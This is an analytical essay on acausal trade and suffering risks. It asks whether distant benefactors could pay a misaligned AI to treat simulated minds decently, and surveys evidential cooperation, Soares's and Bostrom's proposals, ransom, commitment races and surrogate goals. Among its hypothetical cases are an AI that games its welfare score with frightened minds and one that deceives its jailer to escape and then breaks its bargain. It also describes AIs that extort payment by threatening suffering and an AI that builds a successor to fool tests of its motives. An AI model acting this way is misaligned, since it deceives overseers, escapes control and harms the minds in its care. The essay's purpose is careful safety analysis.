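The usual test of someone's decision theory is Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in them. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) reports a survey in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers took both boxes and about 20 per cent took one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. A poll of philosophers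 is weak evidence about superintelligences, but it shows that the decision theory that acausal trade requires is not the obvious default. If the welfare AI reasons causally, distant payments won't change what it does.

The benefactor also has to be updateless, because an evidential agent that had proved the AI treats its minds decently would then keep its resources. DiGiovanni rejects updatelessness because he cares only about the real world and sees no independent reason to honour a policy that made sense only before he learned which world was real. A benefactor who agreed with him would also keep its resources.

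Whether the welfare AI's goal covers distant minds depends on how its score counts minds, which its designers may never have considered. If the score counts living human minds anywhere, a mind in another branch counts as much as one at home. If it counts only minds in a register that the AI keeps of its own population, the benefactor has nothing to offer the AI. The second design seems more likely, because the designers tested the score on minds whose reports they could collect.

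Accurate modelling is harder for the benefactor than for the AI. The AI only has to work out what a fairly ordinary altruist would want, while the benefactor has to identify one peculiar goal among all those that AI designers could create by mistake. The benefactor also has to know what a human mind is. A benefactor made by humans already knows this, but one from another planet would have to pick out our species from all those that might have evolved.

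The benefactor also has to tell AIs that would honour the bargain from AIs that would take the payment and change nothing. If it can't, it might still pay because it expects, say, six in ten to be honest. But then each AI receives the payment whatever it does, and does better by cheating. The payment changes an AI's behaviour only if the benefactor would have predicted differently had that AI decided otherwise.

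The possible gains are large, because each mind the benefactor adds can compensate the AI for treating about 33 of its minds decently. Since the added minds are contented, the benefactor may even be glad to have them. But a benefactor that likes contented minds would have built many of them anyway, and the AI gets those without doing anything in return. Only minds that the benefactor would otherwise have left unbuilt count as payment. If it has already filled its territory with contented human minds, it has little left to offer.

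The last condition is that both sides agree on how many extra minds the benefactor will build. The AI needs at least 3 × 10²³, and the benefactor might be willing to build up to 9 × 10²³. Any number in between leaves both better off, but if the AI insists on 8 × 10²³ and the benefactor offers only 5 × 10²³, the trade fails. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory, selects the number that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If *x* is the number of extra minds in units of 10²³, the gains are *x* − 3 and 9 − *x*, and their product is greatest at *x* = 6, the figure in the example. Neither side has to use this rule, and each has a motive to favour one that gives it more. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats cooperation between distant agents as a bargaining problem of this sort, in which no party is sure of the others' values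 or circumstances.

### Oesterheld's argument for cooperating with everyone

Oesterheld's proposal requires much less knowledge of any particular partner. An agent cooperates with distant agents because its own choice is evidence about the choices of agents who reason the same way. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and writers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

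Oesterheld starts with a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people, who cannot communicate, each send in a C or a D. A C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19, and a D adds $5 to the sender's own. Whatever the others do, a player gets more by sending D. But if all twenty send C, they get $38 each, compared with $5 each if they all send D. The organiser tells the players that he chose them because they reason in similar ways about strange problems like this one. Oesterheld argues that they should therefore send C, because a player who does so has reason to expect that more of the others will too.

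This takes less similarity in a larger group. Sending C is worthwhile if it raises the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5, since the sender gives up $5 and gets $2 from each of them. With 19 others, each one's probability of cooperating would have to rise by about 13 percentage points. With a million others, a rise of 0.00025 points would be enough.

The argument for extending this to the universe at large has six premises:

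1. The universe, or the multiverse, is big enough to contain very many intelligent agents whom we can never meet.
2. Some of them reason about such problems as we do, so our decisions are evidence about theirs.
3. Some of those agents have different goals from ours.
4. They care about what happens in our part of the world, and we care about what happens in theirs.
5. Each side can sometimes advance the other's goals at low cost to its own, and can find out roughly what those goals are.
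6. Evidence about what distant agents will do is a reason for choosing one act over another, even when the act doesn't affect them.

If all six hold, an agent should help distant agents achieve their goals whenever they would gain far more than it would lose. Oesterheld concludes that all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals, with the weights set so that each cooperator gains equally from the compromise.

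His main example bears directly on rescue. Someone who cares only about suffering lives in a world with little of it left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or found a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art and interesting lives has already made her world very interesting but has left much misery in it, including wars, loneliness and blood sports. She could relieve it with little loss to the art. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to found the society is evidence that the second relieves the misery, and both gain without anyone travelling or identifying a particular victim.

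This differs from the benefactor's trade in who helps whom. Oesterheld explains in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* that the help an agent receives need not come from those it helps. An agent may help a species that can never do anything for it, because that makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help the agent. Nobody has to check whether the others cooperated, because it's enough to know before choosing that they reason similarly.

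Learning a lot about a partner seems to help ordinary acausal trade but harm ECL, according to a comment under *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a list of common objections with replies. Oesterheld illustrates the harm with a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting how people will play Hofstadter's game. He tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will send D. Her own choice is no longer evidence about theirs, so she sends D too. The other players hear similar predictions and do the same, which makes the predictions come true. The players avoid this only if they commit to cooperating before he speaks, or are updateless. Finnveden argues more generally in *Implications of ECL* that evidential agents can influence only what they haven't yet learned, so learning more can reduce their power.

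The welfare AI could take part in ECL without knowing of any particular benefactor. It would treat its minds decently, because many distant agents dislike suffering and it would give up only 3 per cent by doing so. In return, it would expect some agents to build human minds with perfect reports. But few agents would do so unless they knew that someone wanted this. An AI with a common goal, such as gathering as much energy as possible, could expect others to guess it.

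### Whether the correlations are strong enough

The calculation for a million players suggests that even very weak correlations would suffice with enough agents, but that depends on who the correlated agents are. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that an agent's choices may give it much more evidence about agents who share its values than about agents who don't.

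In the earlier example, the suffering-reducer can give up 1 unit of what she wants to provide 100 units of what others want. If she cooperates, agents who reason as she does probably cooperate too. Those who share her values each give up 1 unit of what she wants, while those with other values each provide 100 units of it. If a tenth of these agents have other values, then for every thousand agents she loses 900 units and gains 10,000. If only one in a thousand has other values, she loses 999 and gains 100. A larger universe doesn't help, because it multiplies the loss and the gain equally.

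Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) gives a reason to expect the unfavourable case. He compares correlated decisions to similar animals. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, it is usually because they share an ancestor, and convergent evolution is much rarer. Similarly, two agents whose decisions are correlated have probably been shaped by similar genes, experiences or designs, which also influence their values. He asks whether a woman called Alice before lunch or a random cooperator from somewhere in the multiverse is more likely to make the same decision as Alice after lunch. Almost everyone would pick the earlier Alice, because she shares all of the later Alice's values.

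Buhler says ECL can change what Alice does only if she has counterparts with different values, can find out what those values are and how common each is, and knows what would serve them better than her current work does. He thinks she fails the second condition. Her decisions depend on her mood and on who suggested the idea to her, so even a slightly different Alice might decide otherwise, and she has no practical way to find out which strangers decide as she does. If she guesses, she is more likely to give something up for nothing than to gain.

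By the arithmetic above, cooperation is worthwhile only when the share of counterparts with other values is large enough for the stakes, however many counterparts there are. This limits a reply Buhler mentions, that the number of counterparts might be enormous or infinite, so that even a tiny share with other values could bring large gains.

A better reply comes from Hofstadter, whom Oesterheld quotes. Schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 all get 39, whatever they want, because they work the answer out rather than choose it. If whether to cooperate also has a correct answer, agents that reason well will reach it whatever their goals. This is hard to believe of Alice, with her moods, but easier to believe of two superintelligences that have each used a star's energy output to study decision theory. DiGiovanni doubts that this reply is enough to defend ECL, and thinks his objection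 probably applies to advanced superintelligences as well as to humans and early AIs.

The dispute also concerns what a decision is. Many defenders of cooperation between distant agents share Nesov's view that an agent is an algorithm. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni objects that algorithms are abstractions we use to describe physical processes, and that the intuitions behind the view come from cases too strange to be reliable. One person who replied had adopted the view because an AI that knows its own code can define the consequences of an act as whatever follows logically from its code producing that act. But they said they didn't know how to apply this to humans, who don't know their own code. So ECL may suit the two AIs in this story better than it suits humans.

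Other critics doubt that anyone could use the theory well even if it is true. One commenter on another copy of the list of objections and replies warns that a small piece of misleading evidence would bias every correlated decision across the multiverse. Buhler quotes Carlsmith, who has argued for acausal influence but strongly suspects that any attempt to use it at our present level of understanding would look very misguided in hindsight. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the research on ECL took place, says the subject is not currently a research priority.

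The welfare AI might still cooperate, but it would need evidence that agents with other goals decide as it does, not just agents that share its goal. The agents most similar to it are other welfare AIs, and they have no reason to want decent treatment for the minds.

### Why present humans have nothing to offer

The AI researcher Nate Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that a superintelligence's ability to trade with agents it never meets doesn't imply that it would trade with the people who built it. He was responding to the suggestion that an AI that wants only paperclips might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

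Soares agrees that such an AI would cooperate with a suitable partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but says it would do so only because that brings more paperclips. Against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, the AI defects, because the rock's move doesn't depend on the AI's. Newcomb's problem also turns on whether the other side's move depends on yours. With the standard prizes, you should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, which is barely better than chance. But if it filled the boxes without regard to what you would do, you should take both.

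Soares thinks people are like the rock. Imagine that someone keeps the paperclip AI locked in a computer and offers to release it in return for half the universe. (Soares thinks that in reality it would hack its way out.) The jailer studies its code, doesn't fully understand it, and puts the chance that it will pay at 50 per cent. That is a quarter of the universe in expectation, which looks better than waiting for the next lab's AI, so the jailer lets it out. Long afterwards, the AI asks whether the jailer would have acted differently if it had been a cheat. It concludes that the jailer wouldn't have, because the jailer couldn't tell the difference. The AI therefore keeps everything and gets twice as many paperclips as it would have by paying.

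Although an honest AI would have a motive to make its mind readable, a dishonest one would have a stronger motive to seem readable. It could even cheat us while satisfying other superintelligences. For example, Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in the obscure parts of its mind and cooperates only with those clever enough to find it. We would also have to state what we wanted the AI to do with our half of the universe so precisely that it could not misread us. Anyone able to do all this could build an AI that shares our values and would not need a bargain.

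Soares also considers smaller payments, such as a single star system. That is such a tiny share of the reachable universe that the AI would hand it over if it saw even a minute chance that its release had depended on its honesty. To rule out that chance, the AI would need evidence as strong as about 75 coin tosses all coming up heads, or odds of about 4 × 10²² to one. He thinks a superintelligence willing to use a star's worth of resources to study its makers could become that confident, because the jailer really wasn't looking in the right place.

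Distant aliens with surplus matter might pay a paperclip AI to spare some of its makers, or aliens at its border might buy stored scans of their brains. Soares doesn't rule this out, but says that in either case we would have traded nothing. We would have wrecked our part of the universe, and kind strangers would have made up for part of the damage. He also doubts that they would buy us much. To get humans half a universe, the strangers would have to make half a universe of paperclips somewhere else, and they can create flourishing civilizations with fewer resources where a friendly AI is already in charge.

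The price argument has less force for locked-in suffering, because a benefactor can create happy lives anywhere but can end suffering only where it occurs. Decent treatment would also require the welfare AI to give up only about 3 per cent of its minds, far less than half a universe.

In the comments, Wei Dai, who devised an early version of updateless decision theory, asks about branches in which humanity succeeds. Unless success is hopelessly unlikely, those branches should have roughly comparable weight to the ones where we fail, so the survivors could pay. Soares replies that survivors who want good lives can get them in their own branch without spending resources on a trade. They would also have trouble working out what had gone wrong in other branches. Perhaps 1 per cent of branches survive, 1 per cent contain a paperclip AI, 1 per cent an AI that builds gold obelisks, and so on. He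 grants that survivors might still spend some stars on a mixture of likely goals, in return for humans getting an asteroid in many branches.

A benefactor who pays only for relief from suffering could leave out AIs that make paperclips or obelisks, unless making them involves suffering minds. But there may be many ways of getting welfare wrong. If the two branches have equal weight and the benefactor divides its 6 × 10²³ minds' worth of resources equally among 100 distorted goals, the welfare AI's share would compensate it for treating at most 2 per cent of its minds decently.

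Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, accepts the case against humans receiving large fractions of the universe. He still thinks it somewhat likely that a misaligned AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want, and says that Soares almost concedes this at the end. He adds that the same AI might kill a huge number of people while taking power.

Whether relief comes from trade or charity makes no difference to the minds under the welfare AI. It matters to people now because they can't increase charity by promising anything, but they might be able to build an AI that charitable strangers could influence with few resources.

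### Bostrom's cookie

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposes a fallback in case nobody can specify human values in time. We would give our AI a goal that makes it follow the lead of other AIs in the multiverse, some of which may have turned out well. Bostrom calls this kind of plan a "Hail Mary", after the long, desperate pass at the end of an American football game.

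In earlier versions of the plan, our AI would have copied whatever alien superintelligences build, or followed the instructions they would give if asked. Copying requires a measure of similarity by which a small human is more like a large human than like a cylinder of the small human's size. Following instructions requires a way to pick out alien minds within our AI's picture of the world and work out what they would answer. Bostrom's new version uses acausal trade instead. He would give the AI a porous value, which is a goal that distant agents can satisfy with few resources and the AI cannot satisfy alone, so that they can gain influence over it by satisfying that goal.

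In his example, the AI wants every Hubble volume, a region about the size of the observable universe, to contain at least one "cookie", a small object such as a particular 1-megabyte data file. Our AI can make cookies only in its own region. An alien superintelligence that wants our AI to look after the people on Earth makes a cookie in its own region, and our AI looks after them in return. The aliens don't need to know anything about those people, because our AI can find out what they need.

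Bostrom wants a cookie to have five properties:

- A superintelligence can build it cheaply, so that the trade wastes little.
- We can program it into an early AI.
- Another civilization at our level would have difficulty discovering the recipe. Otherwise our AI might pay for cookies to people who cannot trade acausally.
- Another superintelligence can easily discover the recipe.
- Superintelligences are unlikely to make it as a side effect of something else.

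The third and fourth properties are in tension, but a superintelligence doesn't have to guess the recipe on its first try. It could make a septillion (10²⁴) different files using a trivial share of its resources, which our civilization could not do.

Bostrom shows that human DNA would fail as a recipe, though it seems like a good one because only AIs with human-like makers should know it. In a small universe, nobody else has our DNA, so nobody finds the recipe. In a universe big enough to contain our DNA twice, other species have built so many AIs that want their makers' DNA that almost any plausible genome will satisfy one of them. An alien AI could make a plausible genome at random, so the recipe would no longer select partners like us.

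The AI can combine the porous value with its main goal. Let *U*₁ be how well the main goal does, and *U*₂, which runs from 0 to 1, the share of alien AIs that have built a cookie. The total is then:

- *U* = *U*₁(1 + γ*U*₂) + ε*U*₂ if *U*₁ is zero or more
- *U* = *U*₁(1 + γ − γ*U*₂) + ε*U*₂ if *U*₁ is negative

The weight γ sets how much the AI values cookies, and ε is a tiny number that gives cookies some value even when *U*₁ is zero. With γ at 0.1, a world in which every alien AI has built a cookie is worth 10 per cent more to our AI than the same world with none. The second line makes cookies raise the total when *U*₁ is negative. If *U*₁ is −100, the total rises from about −110 with no cookies to about −100 when every alien AI has built one.

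Bostrom then supposes that the designers fail, and that *U*₁ turns out to be a desire for paperclips in an AI that controls 10¹¹ galaxies. He says that the AI would trade away up to 10⁹ of them to raise *U*₂ by one percentage point, and that even a small part of this would leave humans with a thousand galaxies. But his formula gives 10⁸, not 10⁹. Starting from no cookies, a rise of 0.01 in *U*₂ multiplies the value of the AI's galaxies by 1 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 1.001, so the rise is worth a thousandth of them. The printed figure would be right if γ were 1 instead of 0.1.

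| | Bostrom's figures | From his formula with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies the AI would give up for one percentage point of *U*₂ | 10⁹ | 10⁸ |
| Alien AIs capture 1% of that | 10⁷ | 10⁶ |
| 1% of those AIs are friendly to humans | 10⁵ | 10⁴ |
| Human-friendly values have 1% of the say in those AIs | 1,000 | 100 |

The correction barely weakens his argument that a small amount of motivation can have a large effect, because a hundred galaxies would be more than enough for everyone now alive. The three shares of 1 per cent are only illustrative, however, and if each were a tenth of a per cent, humans would get a tenth of one galaxy.

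By the same formula, decent treatment of all the welfare AI's minds would lower *U*₁ by about 3 per cent, so the AI would agree only if this raised *U*₂ by about 30 percentage points. If outsiders can offer only one point, the AI will treat at most about 3 per cent of its minds decently. With Bostrom's shares, friendly outsiders would control a hundred galaxies' worth of resources. That is enough to compensate the AI for a 3 per cent loss in about 3,300 galaxies, so it would treat minds decently in roughly one in 30 million of its 10¹¹ galaxies.

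The design of *U*₂ matters as much as the size of γ. If *U*₂ were the share of all Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, and only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contained a superintelligence, no trade could raise *U*₂ noticeably and the AI would ignore cookies. Counting the share of superintelligences avoids this, but then alien AIs could gain influence by copying themselves. Bostrom would therefore count only AIs that arose independently. He would also count only a fixed number of the nearest AIs, because if too many could bid, each one's share of the influence would be worth no more than the cookie.

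The AI might also find that others are making its cookies anyway, to trade with someone else, and stop giving anything in return. To prevent this, Bostrom adds an exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if its maker built it to trade with this AI. The designers would then have to define in code what would have happened if the AI had wanted something different, which is much harder than describing a file.

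The designers have to install the porous value before the AI takes over, and designers who fail to specify human welfare may fail at this too. But if they succeed, the welfare AI will care about distant regions even if its own score doesn't cover them. They also don't need to make the AI's mind readable to humans, as Soares's jailer would, because only other superintelligences have to predict it.

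A porous value doesn't restrict who can trade for the influence. Bostrom's example assumes that the AIs that aren't friendly to humans are indifferent on balance. If some of them wanted the minds to suffer more, they could make the same cookie and ask for more suffering in return.

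## Which AIs would accept payment, and when payment becomes ransom

Outsiders can pay an AI to stop causing suffering only if it also values something else that they can supply. For example, a benefactor can offer the welfare AI contented minds. Outsiders have nothing to offer an AI that wants only misery. Between these extremes, how much they must offer depends mostly on why the AI causes the suffering.

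### Why the AI causes the suffering

Baumann's division of s-risks into incidental and agential is too coarse for deciding what to offer an AI to stop. Two AIs that cause suffering incidentally may lose very different amounts by stopping, and an AI that intends harm may want it for its own sake or only as a bargaining tool.

| Why the AI causes suffering | Illustration | What it gives up by stopping |
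|---|---|---|
| By-product | Its factory workers have minds that suffer, and the suffering does no work | The cost of another design |
| Useful means | It trains workers with pain because they learn faster that way | The faster learning, unless another method works as well |
| Part of a distorted goal | The welfare AI builds frightened minds to raise its score | 3 per cent of its score, or far more if the score counts misery itself as happiness |
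| For its own sake | A dictator has built it to punish his enemies forever | Everything it wants from the victims |
| Leverage | It has no use for suffering but expects someone to pay it to stop | Nothing except the payment |

How much an AI would lose by replacing pain depends on what the pain does. An AI that trains workers with pain needs a signal that makes them avoid mistakes, and a painless signal may work just as well. If workers learn more slowly without real pain, the AI could lose a lot by replacing it.

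An AI may also have several motives at once. The welfare AI might build frightened minds for its score, train its guards with pain, and keep a few billion more minds in misery, hoping someone will pay for their release. A buyer could make a separate offer for each group, but paying for the last group would reward the AI for creating it.

### What the AI would charge

An AI accepts an offer when *q* × *P* is greater than *L*, where *P* is the payment, *L* is what the AI loses by changing course, and *q* is the probability it assigns to being paid if it changes course. The AI measures *P* and *L* by its own goal. This is the rule *D* × *b* > *c* from the dilemma against a near copy, applied to a buyer who pays only if the AI changes course.

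Three hypothetical AIs each have a territory worth 1,000 units by their own goals. A factory AI could switch to a painless design that would reduce its output by 0.1 per cent. A proxy AI resembles the welfare AI, but decent treatment would lower its score by 30 per cent instead of 3. A sadistic AI would lose all 1,000 units if it ended the suffering.

| | Loss | Payment must exceed, if *q* is 0.5 | Payment must exceed, if *q* is 0.05 |
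|---|---|---|---|
| Factory AI | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Proxy AI | 300 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Sadistic AI | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

A benefactor with a territory of the same size can produce at most 1,000 units of what any of these AIs wants. That is easily enough for the factory AI, even if that AI thinks payment is unlikely. It is enough for the proxy AI only if that AI's credence in payment is above 0.3, and at a credence of 0.5 the benefactor would have to hand over 600 of its 1,000 units. With those 600 units it could instead relieve the workers of almost 300 factory AIs, so a benefactor that wants to reduce suffering as much as possible would trade first with the AIs that accept the smallest payments.

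The sadistic AI would refuse even a guaranteed payment of all 1,000 units, because it already has that much. If it wants only suffering, a richer benefactor would fare no better, because the benefactor would have to pay in suffering. The payment would have to contain more suffering, by the AI's own measure, than it stops, so the trade would make things worse. A sadist that also wants paperclips would accept at least 1,000 units' worth of them. Some AIs that look sadistic may really want something that only resembles suffering, such as recordings of screams, which a benefactor could make without creating any minds. An AI with a distorted goal like this may accept a small payment.

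### Prices that grow with the territory

In most proposals for paying a hostile AI, the AI would have to spare one planet. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes paying ten planets to an AI that takes over the world but leaves humans alone. Matolcsi would make the offer through simulations, but regards it as essentially an acausal trade. He would reduce the payment for each human killed during the takeover, and would still pay two planets if the AI only let some human population live on in freedom. An AI that wants paperclips gives up one planet and may gain ten, so it accepts if it thinks the chance of being paid is above 10 per cent.

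This price doesn't depend on the size of the AI's territory. But the welfare AI would lose 3 per cent of its score on every mind it treats decently, so the price of decent treatment everywhere rises in proportion to its territory. The last column of the table assumes that the buyer offers ten to one, as Matolcsi does.

| AI's territory | Loss from sparing one planet | Loss from decent treatment everywhere | Payment for decent treatment at ten to one |
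|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 galaxies | 1 planet | 30 galaxies | 300 galaxies |
| 100,000 galaxies | 1 planet | 3,000 galaxies | 30,000 galaxies |
| 10 million galaxies | 1 planet | 300,000 galaxies | 3 million galaxies |

A benefactor that also holds 10 million galaxies would have to spend 30 per cent of them to relieve the largest territory in the table. If it will spend only 300 galaxies, it can relieve the minds in 1,000 galaxies, which is everyone in the smallest territory but only one mind in 10,000 in the largest. A thousand benefactors could together relieve the largest territory by spending 3,000 galaxies each, though each would prefer that the others did so.

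The price doesn't grow if the AI has to give up resources only once to change course. For example, if it could redesign its minds to be contented without extra computation, it would lose only the resources spent on the redesign. The price also doesn't have to grow if the AI's goal has a limit, which the welfare AI's score does not. Matolcsi expects the easiest bargains to be with AIs that want only to survive, to protect their reward signal or to finish a large but bounded task, because another planet hardly matters to them. If an AI that wants only to survive runs suffering guards in a million galaxies, a benefactor could offer to keep a copy of it running somewhere safe, which takes the same few computers however many guards the AI has.

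Even a fixed price can be too high if the branches that would pay it have little measure. Matolcsi quotes Nate Soares, who suspects that humanity's success or failure is already largely settled. Soares says that if 75 even-odds quantum coincidences separate us from success, the successful branches could barely buy one star for the failed ones with all the matter they have. Matolcsi doesn't believe our chances are this poor. He also asks why we should count coincidences from today and not from 200 years ago, since an AI could trade with any branch in which a similar civilization succeeded.

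### How willingness to pay invites ransom

If AIs can predict that benefactors will pay to stop suffering, some may cause it to get paid. A payment to stop a harm is ransom if someone created the harm, or continues it, because somebody would pay to stop it.

Suppose that an AI with no use for suffering could fill a galaxy with miserable minds at a cost of 1 unit. It thinks there is a 40% chance that a benefactor would pay it 5 units not to. The threat is worth 2 units to it in expectation and costs at most 1, so it makes the threat. It can do this without sending a message, by adopting a policy of building the minds unless the benefactor pays and waiting for the benefactor to predict that policy. The benefactor, unlike a paperclip maximiser, is vulnerable to this threat because it cares whether strangers suffer.

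When the benefactor pays, it loses resources but nobody suffers; the suffering comes from deals that fail. Suppose that ten of 100 AIs would cause suffering for their own reasons and the other 90 would cause none. The benefactor offers to pay any AI that refrains, and eight of the ten accept. But the other 90 now threaten to cause suffering so that they will be paid too, and one in ten of their deals fails. Those nine AIs carry out their threats, so together with the two that refused payment, eleven AIs now cause suffering instead of ten.

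### Threats, trades and the disputed baseline

To tell ransom from ordinary trade, we need a no-deal baseline, which is what each side would do if no payment between them were possible. Refusing a threat leaves someone worse off than at this baseline, while refusing a trade does not. The welfare AI would run its miserable minds even in a universe with no benefactors, so paying it to treat them decently is a trade. The 90 AIs in the example would have caused no suffering in such a universe, so paying them is ransom.

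Matolcsi argues that his offer is not a threat, because an AI that refuses can still expect to have a server to run on, and with most goals it would benefit from somebody having created extra simulated versions of it. He rejects proposals to threaten simulated AIs with eternal torture, mainly on moral grounds.

The baseline is harder to find when the AI has no reason of its own to prefer miserable minds or contented ones. Suppose both kinds give perfect reports and need exactly the same computation. In a universe without benefactors, the AI would build whichever kind it happened to try first. Once it knows that benefactors exist, it has a reason to build miserable minds, because someone may pay it to switch. The AI can truthfully claim that it would have built just as many minds anyway, and that they all serve its score. The benefactor can reply that half of the AIs in this position would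 have tried the contented design first. Whether the payment is ransom depends on which design this particular AI would have tried first if there were no benefactors.

The two sides may also disagree about what kind of baseline to use. A benefactor might take decent treatment as the baseline, on the grounds that no one is entitled to keep minds in misery. Every payment to the welfare AI would then be ransom, even though the AI would have run the same minds with nobody watching. For predicting incentives, the useful baseline is what the AI would do without buyers, because comparing that with what it actually does shows how much suffering buyers cause. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* says it is quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade, and that teaching AI systems to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem.

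### Refusing ransom

The obvious reply is never to pay ransom. If the 90 AIs can predict that the benefactor will refuse, they gain nothing by threatening it. The benefactor has to keep refusing even when it has worked out that real minds will suffer as a result, so this policy suits an updateless agent better than one that reconsiders in each case.

But some AIs may persist, perhaps because they misjudged the benefactor or committed themselves before considering how it would respond. If the benefactor refuses, these AIs all carry out their threats, and their victims get no help. If it pays, threats are carried out only in the one in ten cases where the deal breaks down. In the example, refusing leads to less suffering if fewer than nine of the 90 AIs persist. If five persist, seven AIs cause suffering in total, including the two that turned down the original offer. If 20 persist, the total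 is 22. Nobody knows what share would persist.

A benefactor might instead pay only for by-product suffering. This rules out the sadist and the extortionist, but also the welfare AI, whose victims suffer because of its distorted goal. A better rule would cover all suffering that would exist without buyers, whatever the AI's motive. Under either rule, the benefactor has to know why an AI acts as it does, and the AI has a reason to mislead the benefactor. An extortionist could build a successor that sincerely wants frightened minds for their perfect reports, and then give it control of the extortionist's territory. The successor would pass any test of its present motives, so the benefactor would have to find out who built it and why.

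The benefactor could also keep the payment barely above the AI's loss. The factory AI would get a little more than 1 unit for changing its design. An extortionist loses nothing by leaving the miserable minds unbuilt, so it would get almost nothing and have little reason to make the threat. This works only if the benefactor knows how much the AI would really lose. The factory AI has a reason to overstate its loss, and might avoid looking for a painless design that would reduce it, so that the payment stays high. It might also reject an offer that leaves nearly all the gain to the benefactor.

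### Commitment races

An extortionist AI and a benefactor each want to be the first to commit. The benefactor may give in if it knows the AI is irrevocably committed to building the minds unless it gets paid, but the AI may not bother with the threat if it knows the benefactor will never pay. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences tend to be both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats regardless of how those threats arose. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both throw it out at the same moment, they crash.

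Whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the other side's commitments, not on clock time. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit first is worse in acausal bargaining, because many others are predicting the agent's thoughts and acting on their predictions. The agent can't bluff, and the longer it thinks, the more of their commitments it learns about and may have to submit to. So it has a motive to commit before it has thought things through.

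He imagines two AIs that both resolve to punish bullies severely but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Suppose they are dividing 100 galaxies, and the first AI can use only 50 while the second can use them all. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 33 to the first AI and 67 to the second, which is two-thirds of what each could use. The first AI asks for 50 and the second for 67, and each regards the other as a bully. If they have committed to punishment, they go to war over a difference of 17 galaxies. Two sides with different no-deal baselines could fight for the same reason.

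Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence might not foresee this, because although all agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, each benefits from committing before the others, when it may not yet be very wise. Humans get into damaging fights less often, but he points out that they can't edit their own code to make themselves carry out a threat. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

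*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an AI avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment, so that the other side's commitments can't influence it. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the method might keep a small overlap between two demands from growing into a disaster. Making the commitments conditional doesn't obviously help either. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before seeing what the other has done. Each could have promised to back down if the demands clashed. But an AI known to back down invites high demands, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally.

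### Surrogate goals

If some threats will fail whatever anyone does, the parties could try to make those failures harmless. Caspar Oesterheld had an idea for how to do this in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann called it a surrogate goal in a 2017 post.

In Baumann's example, Alice worries that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her own goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere. Alice responds as she would have to a death threat, so Bob does as well as before, but if the negotiation fails, he makes a sphere instead of killing her. A benefactor could adopt the same aversion. In the example with 90 extortionists, nine of them would then make platinum spheres instead of causing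 suffering.

The benefactor would still lose resources whenever it paid. To protect it without creating new problems, the surrogate goal has to meet several conditions:

- It must not interfere with the benefactor's other aims. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur naturally, so Alice can normally ignore them. She could also arrange to care about them only when somebody makes one as a threat, but she would then have to tell threats from trades.
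- Nobody should be able to threaten both goals at once. Baumann suggests caring more about bigger spheres, so that Bob can raise the stakes with a bigger sphere and has no need to add a death threat.
- Bob must believe that Alice really cares. If he thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life.
- Threats should be about as attractive to Bob as they were before. If the surrogate makes them less profitable, he has a motive to punish Alice for adopting it, and the punishment would fall on what she originally cared about. If it makes them more profitable, she will face more of them.

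The last condition is hard to meet when the extortionist knows things that the benefactor doesn't. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* calls this a problem of private information. Suppose the benefactor thinks an extortionist AI would need 10 units of resources either to run miserable minds or to make platinum spheres. If the AI has idle computers and needs only 6 units to run the minds, it will threaten to run them instead of making the spheres. The benefactor could protect itself by reacting just as strongly to half as many spheres, which take only 5 units, but it would then be easier to extort.

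Baumann also sees a conflict between being believed and not wasting resources. We usually infer what others care about from what they do, so an agent that works hard to prevent suffering but does nothing to prevent platinum spheres will seem to care only about suffering. It could prove its sincerity by spending resources on preventing spheres, or its designers could make its goals readable to everyone. A distant AI that can predict the benefactor well enough to trade with it may be able to read its goals anyway, so this difficulty may be smaller in acausal trade than among humans.

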